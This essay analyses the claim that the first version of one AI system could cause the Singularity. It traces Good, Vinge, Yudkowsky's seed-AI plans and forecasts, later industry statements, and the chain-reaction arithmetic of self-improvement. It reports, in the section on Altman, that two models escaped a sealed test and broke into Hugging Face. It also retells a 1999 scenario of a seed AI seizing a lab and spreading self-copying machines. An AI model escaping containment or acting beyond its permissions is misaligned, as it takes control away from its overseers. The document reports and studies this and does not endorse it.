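# Could the First Version of a Single AI System Bring About the Singularity?

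## What would it mean for one system to be the Singularity?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical change in which something more intelligent than human beings comes into existence, and what follows is too fast or too large for people to foresee or steer. Writers disagree about how it would begin. Some have held that the first working version of one artificial intelligence (AI) system would bring it about, with no need for a successor built by people (the first-version claim). Others hold the staged-development view, on which capability grows over a series of versions, each useful and each somewhat better than the last. This view allows for rapid change, since the versions could follow one another quickly.

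Both camps inherited the same short passage from 1965, and a good part of their quarrel comes from reading it in different ways.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in three sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
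2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a runaway series of improvements that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

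Good made the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good's first ultraintelligent machine causes the intelligence explosion by building other machines, so the explosion depends on successors from the start, though people don't design them. In the paper's abstract, Good expects ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declines to guess what principles they will use. "First" here means the first machine to meet Good's very demanding definition, which leaves open how many lesser machines people would have built before it.

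A Gizmodo article is too generous in calling the passage "a simple and elegant proof". If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, and it is a better designer than they are, then presumably it can design something better than itself. That more or less follows, but the argument doesn't establish how much better the next machine would be, how soon it would arrive or how many times the process could repeat. John Storrs Hall, writing on self-improving AI, argues that if people can build an intellect equal to their own, then that intellect can build another equal, but it does not follow that either can go on improving without limit.

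The philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap in the argument with an explicit assumption that he called the proportionality thesis, as Yampolskiy (2015) explains in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. The thesis is that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. If so, a system able to make one slightly better than itself leads, after enough generations, to superintelligence. The induction is valid, but it doesn't show how long those generations would take. The thesis is also an empirical claim that could be false, depending on how much harder AI design gets as systems become more intelligent.

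### Vinge's Singularity and the mathematical kind

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called this the "Singularity", a word Good did not use for it. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, Vinge says he first used the word in print in a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*. That piece, quoted at length in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, compares the coming change to the centre of a black hole, which no one can see into.

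The best-known statement came ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", caused by the creation of intelligence greater than human. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history in the 1950s, but Vinge thought he meant only ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and wrote that without it there would just be a glut of technical riches.

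Vinge listed four ways the Singularity could happen: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Only the first is clearly a single AI system, and Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier. A person can therefore accept everything in his essay and still reject the claim that the first version of a single AI system would bring about the Singularity. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

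"Singularity" also has a separate meaning in mathematics, and the two are often confused. If a quantity doubles in a year, doubles again in six months, then again in three months, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, the doubling times add up to two years. The quantity therefore passes every finite level before two years have passed, and its graph approaches a vertical line at the two-year mark. This is called a finite-time singularity. It is a property of an equation and need not involve intelligence.

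The most famous example is from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this sort to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. They published a prediction that the number of people would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Von Foerster did not really expect infinitely many people, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, which appeared when the paper did. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the day was chosen as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

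People who use such curves for AI mostly take the same attitude. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of the growth equations, says that perhaps nobody in the field believes the quantity will actually become infinite. Something the equations leave out takes over first. So a finite-time singularity in a model doesn't guarantee a Singularity in Vinge's sense, and isn't required for one. AI could improve a thousandfold in a year and then level off, and that would probably be enough to overwhelm everybody's plans.

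### Three readings of one sentence

*The singularity claim*, a short argument map built on Good and Vinge, contains the first-version claim in nearly its purest form: if the first ultraintelligent machine is not docile, its creation "is the singularity". At least three different histories would make this true, so the claim is less definite than it sounds.

On the switch-on reading, the system is far above human level the first time its builders run it, without needing to improve itself. A proponent of this reading has to explain why the attempt just before it showed no such ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered one possible explanation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is that a single key insight might be missing until everything else is in place. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, answered that this is conceivable but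 seldom happens on a large scale, and that one could say the same of any project.

The seed reading assumes a less intelligent starting system. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines a seed AI, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once planned to build one, as a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. It might begin with very little intelligence and reach or pass human level only after many rounds of rewriting. Alan Turing suggested something similar in 1950, a program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, though he assumed that people would teach it. Since a seed AI goes through many versions, "first version" can only mean the one that people write, before the AI writes the rest itself.

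On the threshold reading, the system is only the first to cross some critical line, after any number of earlier versions that fell short. Vinge seems to have imagined the Singularity this way. He expected it to surprise even the researchers involved, and imagined them saying, after a small change to their last model, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters".

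The threshold reading is compatible with staged development. A developer could sell forty versions of a system over fifteen years, each a bit better than the last, and then build a forty-first that can do AI research without help and sets off Good's intelligence explosion. One historian might write that the first ultraintelligent machine caused the Singularity, and another that AI advanced step by step for fifteen years and then kept advancing, faster. Both would be describing the same events, though they could still disagree about whether there was a threshold and how much version forty-one differed from version forty.

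A lot of argument on this topic comes from switching between the readings. If an AI ever causes a Singularity, then for any threshold, some system will have been the first to cross it. The threshold reading is therefore close to being true by definition, and people can easily fall back on it when someone attacks one of the bolder readings. But they can't then conclude that weaker systems will give no warning, or that a small team with the right program could get there alone. Those conclusions follow from the switch-on reading, and perhaps from the seed reading, but not from the threshold reading. Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat the long run of ordinary AI models as a refutation of the threshold reading, even though that reading leads us to expect such a run.

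Even careful writers blur Good's position a little. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits him with the idea of AI systems "increasing their own intelligence", which sounds like a seed AI, but a few lines later describes one system creating a second, which creates a third.

### What counts as a version

All of this assumes that one can tell where a version ends, which with present-day AI depends on how the developer numbers its releases. A developer can train a new model from scratch. It can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on selected material while keeping most of what it had already learned. Or it can leave the model alone and change the software around it, such as the tools the model can use, the notes it can consult, or the number of copies that work together. Any of these changes may make the whole system markedly more capable, whether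 or not the developer gives the result a new version number.

The early picture of a seed AI was a program that edits its own code. A trained model consists mostly of numbers that no one wrote by hand, so a modern equivalent might fine-tune itself, improve its surrounding software, or train a replacement. It is unclear whether the replacement would still be the same system. Yampolskiy raised this problem in 2015, noting that in the strong kind of self-improvement, most of the code may change from one generation to the next, which makes it unclear what the "self" is. He suggested speaking instead of recursive source-code improvement, in which a system tries to create a *different* system that is better at the same goals. That seems right, and it makes the seed AI very similar to Good's chain of machines. The remaining distinction is whether people do any of the building.

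Yampolskiy also distinguished between levels of self-modification. Some computer viruses change their own code only to disguise themselves, without becoming more capable. Other programs tune themselves and improve for a while. A program that optimises other programs for speed, if run on its own code, might become perhaps 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, and would soon stop improving. Recursive self-improvement, in his strict sense, requires a system to improve its ability to improve itself. Inventing a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not. He knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement at the time.

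*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines recursive self-improvement much more loosely, as AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. This definition is more useful for comparing the two views. It covers cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where they do none, and it includes gains that quickly fizzle out. Because the definition is so broad, the presence of recursive self-improvement doesn't show which view is right. For example, a company whose staff use this year's model to write code for next year's is engaged in both recursive self-improvement and staged development.

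Public release is the most visible marker of a version but probably the least informative, because it doesn't change the model. A developer may train, test and discard many models before it sells one, so the public's first version might be the company's twentieth. If AI speeds up the work between releases, the jumps from one release to the next get larger. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists this among the dangers, because society would lose the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems. The company's staff would have seen gradual progress, while everyone else saw a system that was already superhuman when it was released.

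### How long, how large and how many

The passage from roughly human-level AI to something far above it is usually called takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* recounts that Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Takeoff ends when AI reaches an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined.

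Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. He treated the rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making further gains. He expected effort to surge around the time AI reached human level, while difficulty held steady or fell. The *Superintelligence 6* summary set out the argument in ten steps and found it unconvincing. It described the step from a high rate of progress to an explosion as the most controversial.

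Bostrom's durations don't determine how many versions of a system a takeoff involves, since a three-day takeoff could contain one rewrite or a thousand. Other people also use the same words differently. For Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be unprecedented economic growth. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that "slow" has come to mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time because AI contributes to AI development throughout, not just at the end.

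The word "takeoff" combines three questions that are better asked separately. One is how large each step is. Katja Grace, who has studied abrupt advances in technology, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate a single advance delivers at once. The switch-on reading requires an enormous discontinuity, while the staged view predicts few or none.

The time between steps matters as well as their size. A seed AI that made a hundred modest improvements in an afternoon would change too quickly for anyone to study it at any stage and react. Whether the interval between improvements can keep shrinking also determines whether the growth equations contain a finite-time singularity.

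The last question is who takes the steps. Yudkowsky argued that a single intelligence could outstrip the rest of the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson replied that no one project was likely to get so far ahead. Hanson still thought that machine intelligence could have the world economy doubling within months, though people often wrongly class his view as "slow". The engineer Eric Drexler treats the question as a matter of degree. At one end the whole world works to improve a system, at the other a system improves itself with hardly any outside help, and real projects fall somewhere between. Who takes the steps is a separate question from how many are needed, since a project near the self-reliant end might still need forty versions, and many rivals might make the same large jump within a month of one another.

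## Who has said that one system would do it, and by when?

Eliezer Yudkowsky was seventeen when he first worked out a date for the Singularity. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he arrived at 2021 by extrapolating the speed of computer hardware and adding a simple model in which hardware helps to improve hardware. Over the next five years he gave several other dates and described in unusual detail how the Singularity would happen.

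The most extreme version appeared in a mailing-list message, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999). It offered a "hoped-for timeline" in which nothing much happens until 8 January 2008, when a seed AI starts running on spare computing power that people around the world have donated for the day. At 9 a.m. Eastern time it gets past whatever had been holding it back and begins to rewrite itself completely. By 10 it controls a small nanotechnology laboratory in its makers' basement, by 11 the machine it has built there is copying itself throughout the atmosphere, and at 2 p.m. the Singularity occurs.

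The story follows the seed reading, compressed into a working day, but the AI isn't the first that its makers have run. They have been testing AIs for years, the public has grown bored of arguing about it, and industry has found the by-products useful.

### The plan of January 2000

A few weeks later, Yudkowsky (2000) described a much slower beginning in *The Plan to Singularity*. He thought a true mind was "simply too complex" for a single project to build with the money it could realistically raise. He wanted to publish the core software openly and let volunteers improve it. He expected companies to adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and eventually a whole industry would be doing the work.

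There were two lines of software. Flare was a new programming language in which programs could easily carry notes about what their parts were for. Aicore was a general framework for reasoning, to which other people would add modules on particular subjects, such as cash flow or computer code. Leaving out some side branches, the plan went like this:

1. Flare Zero, a rough version of the language with perhaps 50–80% of the intended functions, attracts the first volunteers.
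2. Aicore One can reason about any subject for which somebody has written a module. It improves itself at least as much as Eurisko did, a program by Douglas Lenat that devised its own rules of thumb, but it can't alter its own design or learn a new subject unaided.
3. Flare One completes the language. Flare Two then builds Aicore into it, so that the language itself has a certain amount of common sense.
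4. Aicore Two comes with a shared pool through which copies of the program around the world exchange whatever tricks they have found. Yudkowsky worried that all the interesting results might come in the first two days.
5. Next comes the self-optimizing compiler. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a machine can run. Aicore now understands programs well enough to translate in both directions, so it can read all of its own code and start to optimise it.
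6. In Aicore Three, the modules learn to work together without people to connect them, and the AI can improve on some or all of its own code.
7. Elisson is the seed AI proper, which the earlier releases exist to make possible.

By the sixth step, an AI is improving its own code and sharing the results across the planet. Yudkowsky thought this could start an intelligence explosion, so he wanted a safe set of goals installed by then. But he judged Aicore Three "necessary, but not sufficient". He expected self-optimisation to produce a superbly tuned version of the same design, perhaps with some new tricks, but still unable to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. Yampolskiy makes much the same point with his example of a program that speeds itself up and soon runs out of improvements.

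Elisson was supposed to supply the missing creativity. Its builders would explain every level of its design to it, including the reasoning, and give it "better thinking" as a goal. Yudkowsky thought this might take a centralised effort and more first-rate brainpower than any project in history.

Eventually, a version of Elisson would rewrite itself with much greater creativity, show flashes of smartness and reach the limits of the available hardware. The project would then quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, for a couple of million dollars, and run the latest version on it. If that failed, the researchers would keep working and try again when a significantly better machine was available. If it worked, Yudkowsky expected the AI to go quickly from considerably below human level to considerably above it, because each gain in intelligence would make it better at programming itself. Advanced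 nanotechnology would follow within a couple of hours to a couple of weeks. If the AI got stuck at about human level, which he thought unlikely, he said "we'll probably have to grit our teeth", go public and hope for the best.

The plan is for about ten years of staged development, ending with a seed AI. The last step would be very sudden, but no first version does everything. Elisson would have followed three numbered Aicores, several earlier versions of itself, and possibly one or two failed final runs.

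Yudkowsky thought that AI might spread through the software industry until most programming consisted of telling a computer, in ordinary language, what you wanted. He considered this stage unnecessary and possibly "nearly as bad as nanotechnology", and saw no need to help it along. Although it was a side branch of his plan, it is probably the part that most resembles what later happened.

### Where 2010 came from

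Yudkowsky's plan set a target of 2010, with 2005 preferable. He guessed that at the rate of progress at the time, AI would arrive in 2020 and nanotechnology in about 2010 or earlier, in each case assuming no other technology came first. He also expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world, so AI had to arrive about ten years sooner than he projected. He chose the target as the latest date that seemed to give AI a good chance of arriving before nanotechnology, not as an ordinary forecast.

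His timetable allowed six months to a year for the public release of Flare Zero and about four years for Aicore One to gain a substantial number of users. He warned that these were "wild guesses", and he refused to schedule anything later because any such plan would need almost complete revision. "If we can seed an AI gold rush in four years," he wrote, the rest should be possible in six, which was the time left before the deadline. The rest included the self-optimizing compiler, Aicore Three, Elisson and the final run, which were nearly all of the difficult parts.

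### From a whole industry to one private team

The plan lasted eight months. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 and marked large parts of the document obsolete on 1 September. In a note at the top, he said that an AI industry might not be necessary after all and that the institute did not plan to work in the open. He had compressed the whole timeline into "three stages of a seed AI designed by a private research team".

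He said the reason was that he understood seed AI better, as he had explained in a new version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He now thought it might be possible to build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had expected. If he was wrong, the old plan would still work as a fallback.

This was a large reversal. The view in January was that a mind was too complex for any one project to build, but by September the prediction was that a single private team would build one. The new confidence came from theory, and nobody had written a working prototype in between.

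Yudkowsky explained some of his theory the following January, after a reader noticed that he had moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, doubted the new date. He expected computers in 2008 to have gigabytes of memory and much faster chips, but to still be far too crude to match biological machinery, even if every computer on the planet were connected. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that he no longer pictured the whole human race pooling its computers to run a seed AI, because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary machines.

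He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of a thousand or more. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, so he reasoned that the brain uses most of its parallelism to do quickly what a fast chip can do in sequence. Faster progress in nanotechnology had shortened his timeline too. His range still went up to 2020, but he now considered 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date.

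Another member of the list, Samantha Atkins, asked where she could find the project plans, the funding and the staff. Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. Seven years before the expected date, the project had no code and still needed tax-exempt status, money, engineers and a design detailed enough for them to start on.

### The 2001 milestones

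That August, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the work, which begins with surprisingly modest steps. (GISAI stands for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", a description of Yudkowsky's theory.) The parts of the AI must first work separately, and then work together to produce one "choreographed" thought. The programmers choose this thought in advance and debug the machinery until it comes out, without writing special code for it. After that the AI has to form concepts, going from "three billiard balls" to "three" and eventually to "number", while the programmers also get it to assemble concepts into thoughts and let one thought set off another. Yudkowsky guessed that it would be possible to teach the AI tic-tac-toe somewhere along the way.

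The distance from tic-tac-toe to the Singularity takes up only a few more paragraphs. Yudkowsky divided the whole effort into three stages:

- In stage I the programmers work towards general intelligence, and the AI modifies itself only in unintelligent ways.
- In stage II the AI uses its general intelligence to understand its own design, and rewrites itself in machine code.
- In stage III people teach it, or give it more computing power, until its skills reach human level and carry on to the Singularity. He expected this to go faster than the earlier work.

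He also defined "hard takeoff", a phrase that people still use loosely. It begins when an AI is on a path of self-improvement that needs no significant further help from people and won't stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. He insisted that an AI doesn't begin a hard takeoff merely by starting to modify its own code. He thought a hard takeoff would most likely start some way below human equivalence, but admitted that he couldn't rule out an earlier start, because an AI has advantages that people lack and might not need every ability that people do.

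That uncertainty meant the safety work had to be finished before anyone could know it was needed. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) therefore ruled out any safeguard that relies on the AI having limited intelligence.

This account combines the seed reading and the threshold reading. People build most of the early system by hand, over many versions, and the threshold is the point at which they could leave it to improve itself.

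### How the forecasts turned out

The institute's best guess in this period was that its final-stage AI would pass human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) quotes the sentence as an example of overconfidence. Timelines records that the institute began work on Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. The institute never built a seed AI, and all of those dates passed without a Singularity.

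People disagree about how much this should count against Yudkowsky. He was twenty-one, called the estimate a guess, and said it depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel thinks that twenty or so isn't that young, and that Yudkowsky kept making dramatic, confident predictions.

For a report on how one system could bring about the singularity, I think the wrong dates matter less, because a forecast can miss the year and still be right about how it would happen. But the forecasts have also done badly on how it would happen.

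Yudkowsky expected progress to come from a deep theory, a small team and modest hardware, but Garfinkel points out that it has since depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

Yudkowsky still described a single system doing it after he had given up his dates. In a live debate with Robin Hanson in 2011, the transcript of which is in their book, he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario. A team much like the AI teams of the day would find some deep new insights, work on them in its basement for a while, and produce an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him on speed in an earlier exchange, he had allowed "some number of years" to push the AI up to a critical point. From there it would improve by a factor of somewhere between a hundred and a million before it had nanotechnology.

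On his personal website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he quotes his younger self, "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI. He concedes that the forecast was plainly wrong, but says this was better than giving a range too wide for anyone to refute. He also objects to people who fail at something and then argue that nobody else could do better. That objection is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the method that produced the dates was any good.

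### Goertzel's singularity by 2030

Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010. There he led OpenCog, which was closer in spirit to the plan Yudkowsky had dropped because it was open source. In a 2006 talk, Goertzel argued that ten years might be enough to reach a positive Singularity "if we really, really try". The ten years ended in 2016, but the forecast is hard to score because it depended on how hard people tried.

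In early 2024 he made a firmer forecast, predicting both AGI and a superintelligent successor to it within three to eight years, probably by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027. He did not expect the language models of the time to reach AGI by themselves, but he treated them as evidence of how fast the technology was moving. His own candidate was OpenCog Hyperon, a system that combines many specialised AI programs. He thought an AGI that could write its own code might rapidly become superintelligent. This is the seed reading again, with a long period of human construction before the AI takes over its own development.

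A blogger replied in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) that exponential growth in one technology is not a general law, and that airliners, for example, have hardly got faster in fifty years. The stronger objection is to the last step, because an AI that rewrites its own code may still have to wait for hardware or training data. Goertzel's window is 2027 to 2032.

### Superintelligence as a first product

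Safe Superintelligence came closer to the switch-on reading than anyone else here, at least as customers would experience it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. It announced a "straight shot" with a single product, a safe superintelligence, and Sutskever said that it would do nothing else until then. It set no date, and the plan did not limit how many versions the company could build before releasing that product.

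In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more weight on deploying AI gradually, partly because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He said that even a straight shot to superintelligence would involve a gradual release. He pictured the first superintelligence learning exceptionally quickly but still having to learn each job. He thought AI that learns as well as people do was five to twenty years away.

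### Altman's "in the singularity"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Elon Musk had been making the same claim since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the phrase "the AI exponential".

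None of the three readings fits this very well. Altman didn't name a system that had brought about the Singularity or a threshold that one had crossed, and the models in question came from rival companies over several years. He was describing staged development but used the other side's term for it. His Singularity is slow enough for people to discuss on podcasts while it happens, whereas the one in Yudkowsky's 1999 message would have been over by mid-afternoon.

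Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, answered that today's models fail both parts of the definition, because they neither improve themselves nor exceed human intelligence. A model's internal numbers stay fixed once training ends, and making it smarter takes another training run, which people have to start. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter note that the model involved learned nothing from the break-in.

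This is a good argument against a seed AI that rewrites itself as it runs. It is weaker against Good's version, in which one machine can design the next without changing itself. Their other argument, that human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, also does little against Good's version, because a machine could fail at things any child can do and still be better than people at designing AI.

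Good's version requires machines to do the designing, and the critics and the industry held similar views on how far that had happened. Axios reported in August 2026 that AI was helping to build its successors, but that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. Axios defined the Singularity as starting when machines begin to speed up their own development. Altman could reasonably say it had started by that definition, but he was early by Vinge's stricter standard of greater-than-human intelligence.

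## How could a first system pass human level without a successor built by people?

By the time Yudkowsky wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he had stopped giving dates and was trying to work out what would have to be true for one AI to improve itself past human level. He thought the answer depended almost entirely on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use some of its problem-solving ability to improve its own algorithms or obtain more or faster computers, and the return is how much ability it gains for each unit it uses this way.

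He presented this as an open problem, and much of the paper consists of replies to objections. As a list of premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can build a system that finds ways to improve itself.
2. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, by enough to keep the process going.
3. It can do this with computers that it already has or can quickly obtain, and without further inventions from people.
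4. The process doesn't run out until the system is far above human level.
5. Neither the system nor the people running it stop the process.
6. A system that intelligent can soon act on the world on a large scale.

If all six are true, people build one system to the point where it can start improving itself, and the system does the remaining work. Chalmers gave a shorter version of this argument, part of which appears in *Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that if there is AI more intelligent than people, there will be AI far more intelligent than that, "soon after, absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that gets in the way of this, and almost all the disagreement is about defeaters.

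### How a small change could look sudden

Suppose one unit of improvement enables a system to find k further units. Those lead to k × k more, then k × k × k, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is the first gain divided by (1 − k), which is twice the first gain at k = 0.5 and ten times at k = 0.9. If k is 1 or above, the total has no limit.

If a team raises k by 0.1 a year, starting from 0.5, the total goes from 2 times the first gain to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 over four years. In the fifth year k reaches 1 and the total no longer has a limit. That last step looks like a breakthrough to anyone who sees only the results, but the team raised k by the same 0.1 as in each earlier year.

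Runaway improvement may take a while to become obvious. After 70 rounds of improvement, a system with k = 0.99 has gained about 50 units and a system with k = 1.01 about 100. After 700 rounds, the totals are about 100 and 106,000. Whether that growth is sudden depends on how long each round takes as well as on k.

Yudkowsky borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. Each time they pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out a few more inches, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase according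 to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, before they shut the pile down.

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that k was only about 1.0006. The reaction grew slowly enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, those released during fission itself, had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

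Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing by analogy, but the late neutrons are a useful comparison because they show that k depends on what one counts. AI development as a whole may well have k above 1, since each generation of models helps people build the next. Without people, the same models might have k far below 1. Development would then be staged, with each advance contributing to the next but having to wait for people every time. The first-version claim requires k above 1 for the system alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) extends this idea using a modern measure related to k, and finds that several laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none would pass it alone.

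Fermi could calculate roughly where the threshold was, but Smyth reports that the pile worked when only partly complete, which meant the earlier estimates of k had been too low. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Burtsev points out that existing tests measure what models can do in research, but not yet how much an improvement in one model speeds up the development of the next.

### When the easy improvements run out

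In the arithmetic above, k stays the same. If it instead starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round, because the system finds the easiest improvements first, the gains grow for two rounds, hold steady for one and then shrink. The total is about 8.4 times the first gain. A system with a steady k of 0.9 would end up further ahead without reaching the threshold. The self-applied compiler that Yampolskiy describes is a much weaker case. If its first gain is 20% and its second is 3%, k is 0.15 and the total gain is about 24%.

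Yudkowsky called the pessimistic scenario an "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, each further step takes several times as much work as the last, so returns might grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. If 1,024 units of work yield 10 units of improvement, adding those 10 units to the investment raises the yield only to 10.014, and improvement nearly stops. Chess offers some support for this, because each doubling of a program's computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. But he noted that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware. A system that can invent better algorithms may not need exponentially more work to keep improving.

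Burtsev's version of k makes it easier to see where an explosion might end. His k is the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, counting only the part that survives the development process, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When k is above 1, gains build on one another. In his reference case, capability runs from 0 today to 1, the most that current methods can achieve, and the rate at which research gets harder is 2 divided by the remaining distance to 1. He places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, purely for illustration.

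With a constant feedback of 5, for example, the ratio is 2.5 today, 1.25 at AGI and 0.5 at superintelligence. Self-amplification stops at 0.6, a little past AGI. Progress continues after that, but each gain contributes less to the next. A major scientific advance could raise the limit and restart self-amplification, but if people have to supply the advance, the first system hasn't made the progress alone.

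The first system might pass human level even if k falls, because doing so takes only a finite gain. A system that started slightly below people and improved tenfold might be well past them. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* compares this to a bullet, which has a maximum speed but still goes through skin. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, expect diminishing returns in hardware, learning and code, but think that even non-recursive improvements could together produce a mild form of superintelligence.

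The disagreement is therefore quantitative. A reader in the discussion *[SEQ RERUN] AI Go Foom* compared how much harder each level is to reach than the last with how much more intelligence it brings. If difficulty rises faster, each insight takes longer than the one before. The reader asked what reason there was to expect intelligence to rise faster.

### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's answer came from human evolution. Human brains are built from the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are about four times as large, and humans have been to the Moon. If such a modest biological change had such large effects, further modest changes might do the same.

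He also argued that the improvements did not get harder. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives 3.2 million years for the passage from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If returns had diminished steeply, the second interval should have been far longer. He admitted that this comparison proves little, since nobody can show that the two steps were equally large. He relied more on a general impression that progress in the archaeological record was steady or slightly accelerating.

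His argument from energy is better. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation enables it to do the same thinking on 19%. If additional thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. He conceded that we learn "very little quantitatively" about the returns from this. The argument also doesn't settle whether selection for intelligence became stronger over time, though he thought it almost certainly did. Stronger selection could have produced steady progress even while each step was getting harder.

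Another objection is that apes and humans differ mainly in something that can happen only once. People can pass on what they learn, and there are a great many of them, so a single human brain may deserve much less credit than the Moon landing suggests. Yudkowsky followed this argument through several rounds of reply:

- Language might be a threshold that we have already crossed, which would leave no second gain of the same kind.
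- But people may be only 1% of the way past it. They can't copy a complete skill from one mind to another, as AIs might.
- Then again, going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing.
- If so, it is hard to explain why the printing press and what followed seem to have brought larger gains than speech or writing.

He ended up willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed one-time thresholds, but "extremely skeptical" that none were left. That seems reasonable, though it doesn't establish that a self-improving program could cross the next one. Hanson and Christiano both dispute what evolutionary history shows about AI.

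The comparison also leaves out the feedback loop. Natural selection improved brains from outside, and never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to design the next brain. An AI could use each improvement to look for more. If evolution made steady progress without that advantage, Yudkowsky argued, a mind that has it should go faster and faster once it is able to start. He therefore expected a sharp divide between systems that get stuck and systems that take off. An earlier form of the prediction, in a summary of his 2008 post in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, was that a process turned on itself should "flatline, or FOOM". (Foom is the usual slang for a very fast intelligence explosion.)

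### Where the process could start

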